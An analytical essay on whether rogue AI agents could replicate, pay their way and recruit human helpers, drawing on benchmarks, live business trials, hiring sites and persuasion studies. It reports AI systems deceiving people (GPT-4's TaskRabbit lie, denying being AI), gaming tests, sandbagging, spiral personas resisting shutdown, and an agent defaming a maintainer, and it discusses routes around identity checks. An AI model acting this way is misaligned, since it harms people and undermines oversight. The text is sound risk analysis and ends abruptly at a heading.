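AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks success rates on 11 of the 20 RepliBench families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. That 60% is a success rate, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 15 families out of 20. The 11 families again include some that test taking model weights.

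The pattern across the domains had not changed much by the third quarter of 2025. The top five models were best at getting money and computing power, and they still struggled to set up copies of themselves and keep them running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions and had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

These seem to be AISI's latest published RepliBench scores, and the models tested are now more than a year old. The companies' own reporting isn't designed to provide newer results on replication. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies autonomous replication as a "research category", meaning that it might cause severe harm but doesn't yet meet the company's criteria for the capabilities it formally tracks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still lists the tracked capabilities as biology and chemistry,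 cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also leaves replication out of its four main risk domains, though Google does have an exploratory approach to misalignment.

Other groups have continued to test replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) added a scenario in which the agent is under constant threat of termination. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published a more informative result in May 2026. It told agents to copy a working AI system onto other machines in a test network. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Opus 4, from a year earlier, succeeded in about 5%, according to The Decoder.

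Those agents couldn't reach their own weights, so they installed Qwen, an open-weight model. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out that Palisade had also made the target machines vulnerable on purpose, and the agents didn't have to pay for the machines. Even so, getting a large model to run on an unfamiliar machine is harder than starting a scaffold there, so the weak 2025 scores for "replicating onto compute" are probably out of date.

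Cybersecurity tests provide similar evidence. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off broke into a well-defended simulated network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only months earlier, never did. Keeping an agent running is a different task, but it also requires a long series of steps that each depend on the last, and the models of 2025 tended to fail at such tasks. A late-2026 model would very likely beat the published RepliBench scores by a wide margin.

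### A ruler that ran out

METR now relies on a more indirect measure, a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. It then projected how long the horizon of OpenAI's models might become over the next six months if the trend held. Its worst case for April 2026 was about 13.5 hours, and it thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours. METR considered even that too low for rogue replication, which it called "very unlikely" over the period.

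By the time the six months ended in May 2026, time horizons had become hard to measure. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, as The Decoder reported. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. It considered neither figure robust. The tests had stopped giving clear results just below 20 hours, the level at which the results would have begun to matter.

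That doesn't mean these models can replicate. METR's second reason for its 2025 judgment was that agents do worse in messy real settings than on software benchmarks. It noted that agents able to solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Fraud teams and the police would also be working against a rogue agent. This argument applies regardless of how long the test tasks are, provided agents still do much worse in real settings than on tests. METR's main work on rogue agents in 2026, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, is about agents that AI companies use internally.

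### Why the parts don't prove the whole

According to AISI, a model that fails some of the necessary tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that passes all of them may still be unable to. AISI adds that even a perfect score wouldn't mean that a model would try.

Testing the tasks separately is useful partly because an agent can't complete a chain of tasks more often than it completes the hardest necessary one. If it succeeds at one necessary task 2% of the time, it finishes the chain at most 2% of the time, however good it is at the rest.

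An agent can score well on every separate task and still fail to complete the whole chain. Suppose it succeeds at each of five tasks 80% of the time. If all its failures fall in the same runs, it completes the chain 80% of the time. If the failures are independent, it completes the chain 33% of the time. If the agent fails exactly one task in every run, it never completes the chain, even though it still scores 80% on each task.

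Testing tasks separately also doesn't show whether an agent can get from one to the next. The tester usually supplies whatever the previous step should have produced, such as a funded account or a working password. In a real attempt, the agent would have to carry these things forward itself. Some of the 2023 agents did this badly, handing a job to a second agent without passing on the login. An agent in a real attempt would also have to avoid running out of money halfway through.

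The obvious remedy is to test everything in one run, an approach that *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) contrasts with METR's separate tasks. According to *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for replication and persistence, studies of this kind had counted a separate running copy on an accessible device as success. They often didn't require the copy to last, and they gave too little weight to paying for computing power. So they test the middle steps of the chain together but leave out much of what comes before and after.

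### When a failure can mislead

Failing one task is strong evidence that a model lacks the overall capability only if that task is necessary. Every model failed the identity check in early 2025, but this shows only that one route was closed to agents working alone. In eggsyntax's story, BobClaw rents its server with Alice's login, so nobody asks BobClaw for identification. An agent might also use services that don't check identity, or get help from a person. Black and colleagues say human assistance could close the remaining gaps.

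For a failed test to show that a model lacks a capability, the model also has to have failed because it couldn't do the task. AISI saw models report a task as finished without doing anything, skip parts that seemed ethically dubious, and refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. A refusal is somewhat reassuring, but less so than inability, since a different persona or more training might remove it. A model might also underperform on purpose to look harmless. AISI searched more than 2,700 test transcripts for models reasoning about doing this and found none, but it acknowledged that its monitors might miss some cases.

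A passing score can also overstate what a model can do. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained the hidden answers instead of solving the problem. A simulated cloud company may also have flaws that a real one doesn't, and an agent that exploits them passes the test without showing that it could open a real account.

### Simulated banks and hosts

Simulations probably mostly overstate what agents can do. AISI describes its tasks as simplified versions of the real actions. A simulated host has no fraud team that later reviews new customers, and no record of the same agent's earlier applications. Simulated people may also be easier to scam than real ones, who can ask a friend or stop replying.

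Tests also tend to understate what agents could do. A test usually has one simulated bank or host, and an agent that fails there fails the task. In the real world, it could try many companies with varying standards. If 20 hosts each had a 95% chance of turning an agent away, and their decisions were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one accepted it. Real hosts probably look for some of the same warning signs, so the true figure would be lower, but a test with a single host can't measure it.

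It is hard to tell how large these biases are without letting agents deal with real companies, and that has become harder to justify. AISI used to give agents internet access in some of its cybersecurity tests so that they had the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter limits on internet access and the live monitoring that followed. These changes make the tests safer, but a test can't show whether a real host would let an agent in if the agent can't reach that host.

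## Trials with real money: can an agent earn what it costs?

A sealed-off test can't show whether anybody would pay an agent. A few groups have let agents trade with real people, and most of those agents lost money. The people running the trials usually paid for the inference, did the physical work and stepped in when something went wrong, so even the better results don't show that an agent could cover its own costs.

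### The office fridge

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

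Claudius lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought a lot of tungsten cubes and sold them at a loss. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Employees also talked it into discounts. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days.

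Claudius found real suppliers by searching the web, but it never had to persuade one to sell to it. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and posed as its wholesaler.

Anthropic's follow-up, also called *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect money before ordering. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most helpful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

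Giving it a boss helped less. A second agent, the "CEO", cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. One of its messages celebrates a day with $408.75 of revenue, roughly double the target. (The same message gets a subtraction wrong by $64.)

Anthropic gives no figure for the cost of running Claudius, so the improved margins show only that the shop sold goods for more than it paid for them. Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the project's premise as a business without human input. In practice, people delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got the agents out of awkward deals. Claudius had no means of paying, so it had to go through a human for every purchase.

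The customers were also fairly kind. By the second phase, Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing for bargains. Wall Street Journal reporters, who had not, got their own machine with a starting balance of $1,000 and manipulated the AI into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Futurism reported that the AI also ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

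### A shop and a café

Andon Labs then tried businesses that depend on strangers. In April 2026, its agent Luna was running Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes empty front windows, no price tags and too many candles. The shop had taken in only $2,000 when RetailOwner published *When an AI agent opens a new store*. In that article, one of the founders said Luna could do each necessary task individually, but that turning a profit might need something more strategic. The capability tests are limited by the same gap between doing individual tasks and achieving the overall goal.

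Luna also had trouble keeping track of its own decisions. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that by August Luna had forgotten a staff policy it had written. A visitor in September found no customers and a business losing money fast.

Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, manages a café in Stockholm where humans make the coffee. The café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks, but less than $5,000 of its $21,000 budget remained, according to PBS's *The barista is human*. Some of the money presumably went on one-off opening costs, so the early figures were a poor guide to whether the café could cover its costs.

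The November figures are a better guide. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in, even without counting milk, rent or the barista's wages.

Still, a rogue agent would be unlikely to open a café, because it would do better with work that needs no premises or staff.

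### A simulated year in vending

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which a model manages a vending business for a simulated year. The model has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,018, the top score on LLM Stats' *Vending-Bench 2* in May 2026. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000.

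In a later version, three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 finished first with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

The simulated business could pay for its own inference, which would cost at most $4,600 for the whole year. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. LLM Stats lists Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so the output would cost $1,500 to $2,500. The input would add roughly $1,000 to $2,100 if every message sent the full 69,000 tokens that the agent can hold in its context.

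So an AI agent can cover its costs running a simulated vending business but not managing a real café. The models and businesses differ, but I think demand is probably the main reason.

 The simulation supplies customers whose buying follows a formula, while nobody in Stockholm has to walk into the café.

### Mugs, donations and second-hand snowboards

In 2026 the mathematician Hannah Fry and a small team gave an OpenClaw agent a credit card, access to social media and a set of errands. The agent named itself Cass. Claw Times reports that it ran up over $100 in API fees trying to buy paperclips, failed to buy them, and published all its credentials on a public website.

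The paperclip bill came from resending the whole chat history with every decision, according to *A Postscript about Claude Mythos*. At $5 per million input tokens, $100 buys 20 million. If the history starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 each round, the agent uses those up in about 190 rounds, and an agent stuck on a checkout page can easily take that many.

Fry's team also asked Cass to start a business. Cass designed novelty mugs, opened an online shop and emailed a Guardian journalist to promote the mugs. It earned nothing, according to PulseAugur's *AI agent with credit card fails, leaks passwords, and wastes money*, an automated summary and so a weak source.

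The AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, did better by asking for donations. In spring 2025 its agents spent 30 days raising money for charity and collected about $2,000. Each agent had a computer and shared a group chat, where viewers could offer advice. The money went to the charities, and Sage paid for the agents to run. Donors may also have liked the novelty, which would wear off with repeated appeals.

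Agents can bargain competently when people supply the goods and the cash. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents trade employees' belongings on their behalf, with $100 for each agent to spend. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. The employees then brought in the traded items themselves.

### Freelance work

Digital freelancing suits a hosted agent much better than retail. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation. The projects average 25 hours of professional work each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of projects where the agent's version is judged at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant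 Increase in Digital Labor Automation* relates this standard to what a paying client would accept.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Models released since then would probably score higher.

The projects were worth $144,000 together, or $600 each on average. If Fable 5 were equally likely to succeed at cheap and expensive ones, each attempt would bring in about $97 on average (16.1% of $600), and an agent could make money as long as inference cost less than that. The true figure is probably lower, because the projects agents complete are likely to be the smaller ones.

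The agents in this test earned no money and didn't have to find the work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean that an agent could do a freelancer's whole job. A real freelancer has to win contracts, work out what clients want and get paid, and would soon struggle to find new clients after disappointing five out of six.

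### Agents that are supposed to pay their own way

Agents in the Automaton project must earn money to keep running. The project's creator, Sigil, who wants to release self-copying agents, defines an automaton partly by the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The agents hold cryptocurrency wallets and use them to buy computing power from a service called Conway.

In February 2026, Sigil Wen claimed that thousands of these agents were already running and were using up $1,000 server credits within minutes as they competed to make money on prediction markets and software products. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reports the claim from an interview in which Wen was promoting the project. Even if Wen's figures are accurate, they cover only spending and don't show that any agent had the extraordinary income needed to sustain it.

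Accounts from individual agents are more modest, and nobody has verified them either. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis writes as "Fortune Cat", an agent that had run on Conway for over 230 hours and paid for its own computing. But 230 hours is under ten days, and somebody else could have put enough money in the agent's wallet to cover that, so the payments don't show that it earned anything.

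The blog post *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*, also written in an agent's voice, at least reports both spending and earnings. The agent had $30 a day for inference and earned back about 2% of it. It tried publishing platforms and marketplaces for agents' services. One suspended its account, another rejected every bid, and a third produced no customers. All five of its channels had failed within 40 days. The post is somewhat more believable than the promotional claims because an invented success would be better advertising, but it is still only one unaudited report.

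### Income from theft

An agent that ignores the law has more ways to earn money. In December 2025, Anthropic and the research programme MATS published a test of agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The agents worked on isolated copies of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, so no real money moved. The simulated thefts came to as much as $4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions*.

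That total is weak evidence of what an agent could earn, because the test used contracts already known to be vulnerable. In a second, more useful experiment, agents examined 2,849 new contracts and found two previously unknown flaws. GPT-5 took $3,694 in simulation and its API use cost about $3,476, leaving a profit of about $218, a 6% return.

If the search had found one flaw instead of two, it would probably have lost money. But a single large find could have paid for years of searching. In November 2025, a human attacker took over $120 million from one cryptocurrency application. The average return depends on rare, large finds, so it is very hard to estimate from two. Stronger models should find more flaws for the same money, though the owners of the contracts can use those models too.

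### What an agent has to earn

An agent's daily inference bill is

(input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

with prices in dollars per million tokens. Take Opus 4.6 at $5 and $25. An agent that wakes every half hour, sends 10,000 tokens and writes 500 uses 480,000 input and 24,000 output tokens a day. That costs $2.40 plus $0.60, or $3.00, and the agent hasn't done anything yet.

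Suppose the agent also does ten tasks a day, each with a hundred rounds. At the sizes used earlier, it sends 5.95 million tokens per task and writes 30,000, or 300 per round. At full price, a task costs $30.50. Providers usually charge less for repeated text, and at a tenth of the normal price for that text, a task costs about $4.20. For comparison, LLM Stats also lists a Google model at $0.50 and $3.

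| What the agent does in a day | Opus 4.6 | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Wakes 48 times and does nothing else | $3.00 | $0.31 |
| Ten tasks, with the discount for repeated text | $42 | $4.40 |
| Ten tasks at full price | $305 | $31 |

A busy agent on Opus 4.6 therefore needs to have between $1,300 and $9,200 left each month after all its other expenses. The discount accounts for most of that range.

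The task sizes are invented, but measured costs for newer models are of the same order. On a set of 30 Android programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its highest setting cost $1,574.90 per run in November 2026, or about $52 a task, according to Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026). Android Developers had recorded a cost of $375.70 for GPT-6 Astra in September, or about $12.50 a task. Both models failed more than half the tasks, so the cost per solved task was higher, at about $131 for Sonnet and $45 for Astra.

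Few of the trials come near these sums. The agent with the $50 ledger earned 63 cents a day, which wouldn't pay for the wake-ups on Opus 4.6. Cass earned nothing. Claudius took in $408.75 on one unusually good day. At the CEO's minimum margin of 50%, that would have left about $200, enough for ten discounted tasks, but people did the deliveries for free. Freelancing looks the most promising in theory, since one accepted $600 project would pay for two weeks of discounted work.

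At 63 cents a day, an agent on the cheaper model could pay for its wake-ups indefinitely and still afford a small task on most days. Hosts sell many open-weight models at similar prices. These models earn less, but perhaps not much less. On Vending-Bench 2, the open-weight GLM-5.1 finished with $5,634 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with $7,204. If that ratio held for real work, a tenfold cut in price would easily make up for the lost income. It may not hold, because clients don't pay for work in proportion to its quality.

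If an operator pays, the agent doesn't have to earn anything. People forget to cancel charges as small as $3 a day, so an idle agent could stay on a neglected account for years. Every business in these trials has depended in some way on an operator's willingness to keep it going. Covering its own costs therefore matters mainly for an agent whose operator has stopped paying, and for one that tries to run many copies of itself, since a hundred idle copies on Opus 4.6 cost $300 a day.

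### Few trials and many helpers

Live trials reveal problems that a simulation's designers wouldn't think to include. In one trial, a customer offered an illegal contract for onions, and Claudius and its CEO were ready to accept until a staff member told them about the law. Live trials are much less useful for measuring how often agents succeed. Andon Market, the café and Cass all failed to make a profit, but even if 63% of such ventures were profitable, three failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time, so three trials can't rule out a success rate that high.

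The results overstate what an agent could manage alone, because people helped. Without Andon Labs, Claudius would have had no wholesaler, no deliveries and no way to pay. Publicity also helps, since some people will visit a shop just because an AI runs it.

Other features of the trials make agents look worse. Shops and cafés have costs that a fully digital business avoids, several of the models are now old, and the operators wanted lawful businesses. An agent willing to defraud people would have more ways to earn money, but more people would be trying to stop it.

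A low average income is also less reassuring if agents can copy themselves. If one agent in fifty finds profitable work, it can pass the method on to its copies, and the failure of the other forty-nine matters little. But the copies would compete for the same customers, so the number that could support themselves this way depends on the size of the market, and a vending machine in one office would support very few.

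## Getting people to act for it: hiring, persuasion and pressure

Almost any adult has things that a hosted agent lacks, such as a passport, a face to show a bank's camera, and hands. A helper can pass an identity check in their own name, hold a bank or hosting account, collect a parcel, or restart the agent after a provider has banned it. Restarting matters most for shutdown, because somebody with the agent's identity files and a payment card can get it running again in an afternoon.

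How long a person keeps helping an agent depends on why they help. A willing helper may carry on even after learning what the agent is. A deceived helper will probably stop on finding out, and a coerced one has a reason to go to the police. A request that seems to come from the agent may really come from its operator, and outsiders usually can't tell.

### The TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case dates from 2023, before GPT-4's release. Cox reported for Vice that GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the solution to the CAPTCHA.

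The testers' own record, Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, describes a much less impressive performance. The prompt told the model to hire a human and supplied a TaskRabbit account, a fake name and a debit card with $250 on it. A researcher operated the browser by hand, following the model's typed commands. When a CAPTCHA blocked the model, it proposed giving the puzzle to another copy of itself, which couldn't have seen the images either. The researcher deleted that idea and added a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

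The model does seem to have come up with the lie about the vision impairment itself. But the puzzle had expired by the time the agent had left the worker a five-star review and a 10% tip, and the agent never finished logging in.

The worker was willing to do the job but was deceived about who wanted it done. The test is therefore decent evidence that a 2023 model would lie to keep a helper. But people supplied the plan, the account and the money, so it is weak evidence that the model could have found a helper by itself.

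### Half a million people for hire

Agents can now hire people without a researcher clicking for them. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets software search for people and hire them through an API. Heise's *Rent a human* reports the site's claim that it has more than 500,000 registered people in over a hundred countries. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes jobs that include checking that a shop exists and watering a tree.

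*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) provides the best evidence on what agents ask for. It covers the 303 job posts visible on the site on 20 February, 99 of which came through an API key or a connection built for agents. The number posted by AI agents could be higher or lower than 99, because a person can use an API key and an agent can use the ordinary website. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests that software posted them, but a person may have told it to. The site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 posts, including all 99, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether a job came from an agent.

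One agent account wanted an item delivered to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining "I need a body." Some requests would be very useful to a rogue agent. Eight were for workers to open accounts on the poster's behalf. Five more, all from API or agent connections, offered a few dollars to people who would register on financial platforms and pass the identity check. Every model in the early RepliBench tests failed at identity checks.

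The study contains much less evidence that anybody did the work. Posters had marked 37 jobs as completed, but 35 of those had no worker on record. The paper puts the share of places filled at 0.8% in one passage and about 2.4% in another. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but was neither accepted nor paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent* (2026) describes a reporter's similar experience.

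Plenty of people apply (the median post drew 29 applications), but it isn't clear that agents can get finished work from them. The site was about two weeks old and more than half the posts were still open, so a later count might show more finished jobs. Money is another obstacle, since the median job paid $25 per worker, about 40 days' income for the agent in the last section that earned 63 cents a day.

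*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an agent that hires people gains all their physical abilities, including driving cars and moving objects. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) accepts that an agent can buy physical presence or access that depends on someone's identity, but cautions that Mehta and Deshkumar studied one site on one day. In July, JURIST still described the tasks as small and the agents as usually working for a company or developer, so most of these agents probably had a human operator who wanted the job done.

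The site could also screen the posts. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple rules, which flagged 52 posts with only one false alarm. But they wrote the rules after reading those same posts, so the rules would do worse on new posts, and worse still against a poster who knew the rules.

### Fourteen minutes of conversation

An agent that can't afford $25 could try persuasion instead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, some of them very skilled, in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation lasting about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows the change in ratings compared with a chat about something unrelated.

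| Human persuaders | Shift the humans achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

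An agent posing as a person has to slow down, because nobody types 300 words in under a second. At a human pace, it is only about as persuasive as a champion debater, though that is still more than enough for asking a favour.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. At the prices used in the last section, five replies of that length would cost roughly ten cents in inference, so the conversations would bring in more than they cost if an agent could keep the money.

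A rogue agent would first need to find people to persuade. These participants were taking part in a paid survey and giving away a windfall to a famous charity. Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms' identity and login checks limit whom an AI can reach, and that 14 minutes of a stranger's attention is hard to get outside a study. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. Because the effects fade, an agent is more likely to get a single favour than lasting support.

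Other studies support this. In an experiment that began in August 2025, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every chatbot it tested shifted views on immigration more than a short video of a human advocate did, although comparing a conversation with a video is hardly fair. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an earlier study of 76,977 people and 19 models, in which prompting and the later stages of training raised persuasiveness far more than model size did. If so, an agent that loses access to a frontier model may lose less of its persuasiveness than of its other abilities.

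*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a long deception than any of these examples. It studied romance scams, in which a criminal befriends or courts somebody by text for weeks before steering them into a fake investment. The researchers told 22 participants that they would be texting two people for a week, but one of the two was an AI. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, while 18% complied with the human's.

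With 22 participants, that gap amounts to about six people, so the exact figures don't mean much. But the AI, which the researchers had set up to pass as human, kept up the pretence for seven days. That is much closer to what an agent would need from somebody holding an account for it. People are also in charge in the scam industry, where Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and found that criminal organisations already use language models.

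### Asking whether it is an AI

A helper who suspects they are dealing with an AI can ask. AISI's *RealityTest*, from June 2026, measured how well that works. AISI first had 784 people write the questions they would use to find out, because researchers' own questions tend to be much more uniform. Only 31% asked directly. Others asked whether the other party was married, or suggested a video call. People were especially reluctant to ask outright in dating scenarios, presumably because a real match might take offence.

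AISI then put the questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models. When people asked directly, the text models admitted to being AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. The wording of the question made more difference than the choice of model.

Adding one sentence to the operator's instructions, telling the model never to admit it, cut the rates to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus's rate dropped from nearly 90% to below 5%. Either the operator or the agent could put such a sentence in the agent's identity files. The model can therefore deceive a helper in this way without having any aim of its own, and the helper can't tell from a denial whether the deception was the agent's idea or the operator's.

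### Users who carried the persona

The most devoted helpers on record were unpaid and knew they were dealing with an AI. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), which draws on hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts, describes a wave of ChatGPT users, mostly on GPT-4o, who announced from April 2025 that their AI had "awakened". The characters they described often talked about mysticism, recursion and above all spirals, so Lopez named them *spiral personas*.

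The personas spread because users passed on text. Some users published "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar character in somebody else's chat. Lopez tried a few on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. Others kept "spores", which are effectively identity files: collections of notes that define one persona so that it can resume in a new chat or on another company's model. The AI itself often suggested the move to another provider.

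These personas ran in ordinary chatbot conversations, mostly with no scaffold, timer or tools. Their users filled in for these by posting on the persona's behalf and pasting its messages into other people's threads so that two AIs could talk. One user wrote, "We are being used as copy and paste bots", with a laughing emoji. Lopez estimates in a later CivAI article, *Parasitic AI*, that about 30% of cases grew into a project, such as a website, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights.

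Some users may not have known what they were passing on. In one exchange the personas switched to encoded text, which Lopez decoded. It included a posting schedule and a list of roles for recruits. Models readily write elaborate plans about anything, so the document is weak evidence of a real scheme, but it does suggest that people willing to pass on messages may not read them.

In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and users campaigned until the company brought it back a few days later. According to CivAI, an OpenAI employee remarked that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for its return. Many of the campaigners may just have liked the model, but they still got a provider to reverse a shutdown, which is the kind of help a banned agent could benefit from. About half the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting about spirals after the withdrawal, so a lot of the enthusiasm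 depended on one model.

A reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected to the word "parasitic". The reader argued that if users posted an AI's messages because they believed a sentient being was in trouble, they were acting out of misguided altruism, and that hosts don't normally volunteer to help their parasites. Lopez replied that something can be a parasite even if its host consents or means well, and that the AI had often encouraged the user's sense of self-importance. The dispute is partly about whether these helpers are willing or deceived, and they seem to be some of each. The distinction hardly matters to a provider, because either kind of helper would restart the agent without being paid.

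The bigger weakness is the sample. Lopez sought out these accounts, so the study can't show what share of users become this attached. It also relies on public posts, so it's unclear how much came from the persona and how much from a user who enjoyed playing along. A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, points out that the parasite comparison had so far been mainly descriptive, and asks what it would predict.

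### An attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code because the project requires a human to take part in each contribution. The agent then published a post attacking him by name. Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened, searched the web for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

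At first nobody knew who ran the agent. Its activity record showed 59 hours of continuous work, with the attack coming eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. The record is good evidence that no human was typing every command, but someone could still have given the agent a single instruction, at the start or along the way, to hit back at anyone who refused its code.

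The operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a "social experiment". They said that most of their messages to the agent were a few words long, and that when it reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh reports that the operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single provider saw everything the agent did.

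According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the personality file that the operator published tells the agent in plain English that it is a "scientific programming God", that it should have strong opinions, and that it shouldn't let humans or AIs intimidate it. The file contains no trick for getting round a model's safeguards. It also invites the agent to rewrite it, so it isn't certain who wrote which line.

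Shambaugh believes the operator's account. It fits the activity record, but someone who had ordered the attack would say the same thing, and the operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that nobody ordered the attack, but the operator had created an agent that was quite likely to launch one. Shambaugh argues that the distinction changes little, because the agent was willing to do it either way. That is true for the person under attack, but the distinction matters more to a provider, because banning a malicious operator would deal with one case, while a model that retaliates under a mildly boastful prompt could do so for any customer.

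The attack failed to coerce the project into accepting the code, and the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having. It had more success in persuading readers. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its post and not his. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He knew what OpenClaw was, had already removed much of his personal information from the web, and could spend hours that day writing a reply. Somebody with less time, or with something to hide, might have given in.

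### Threats in the laboratory

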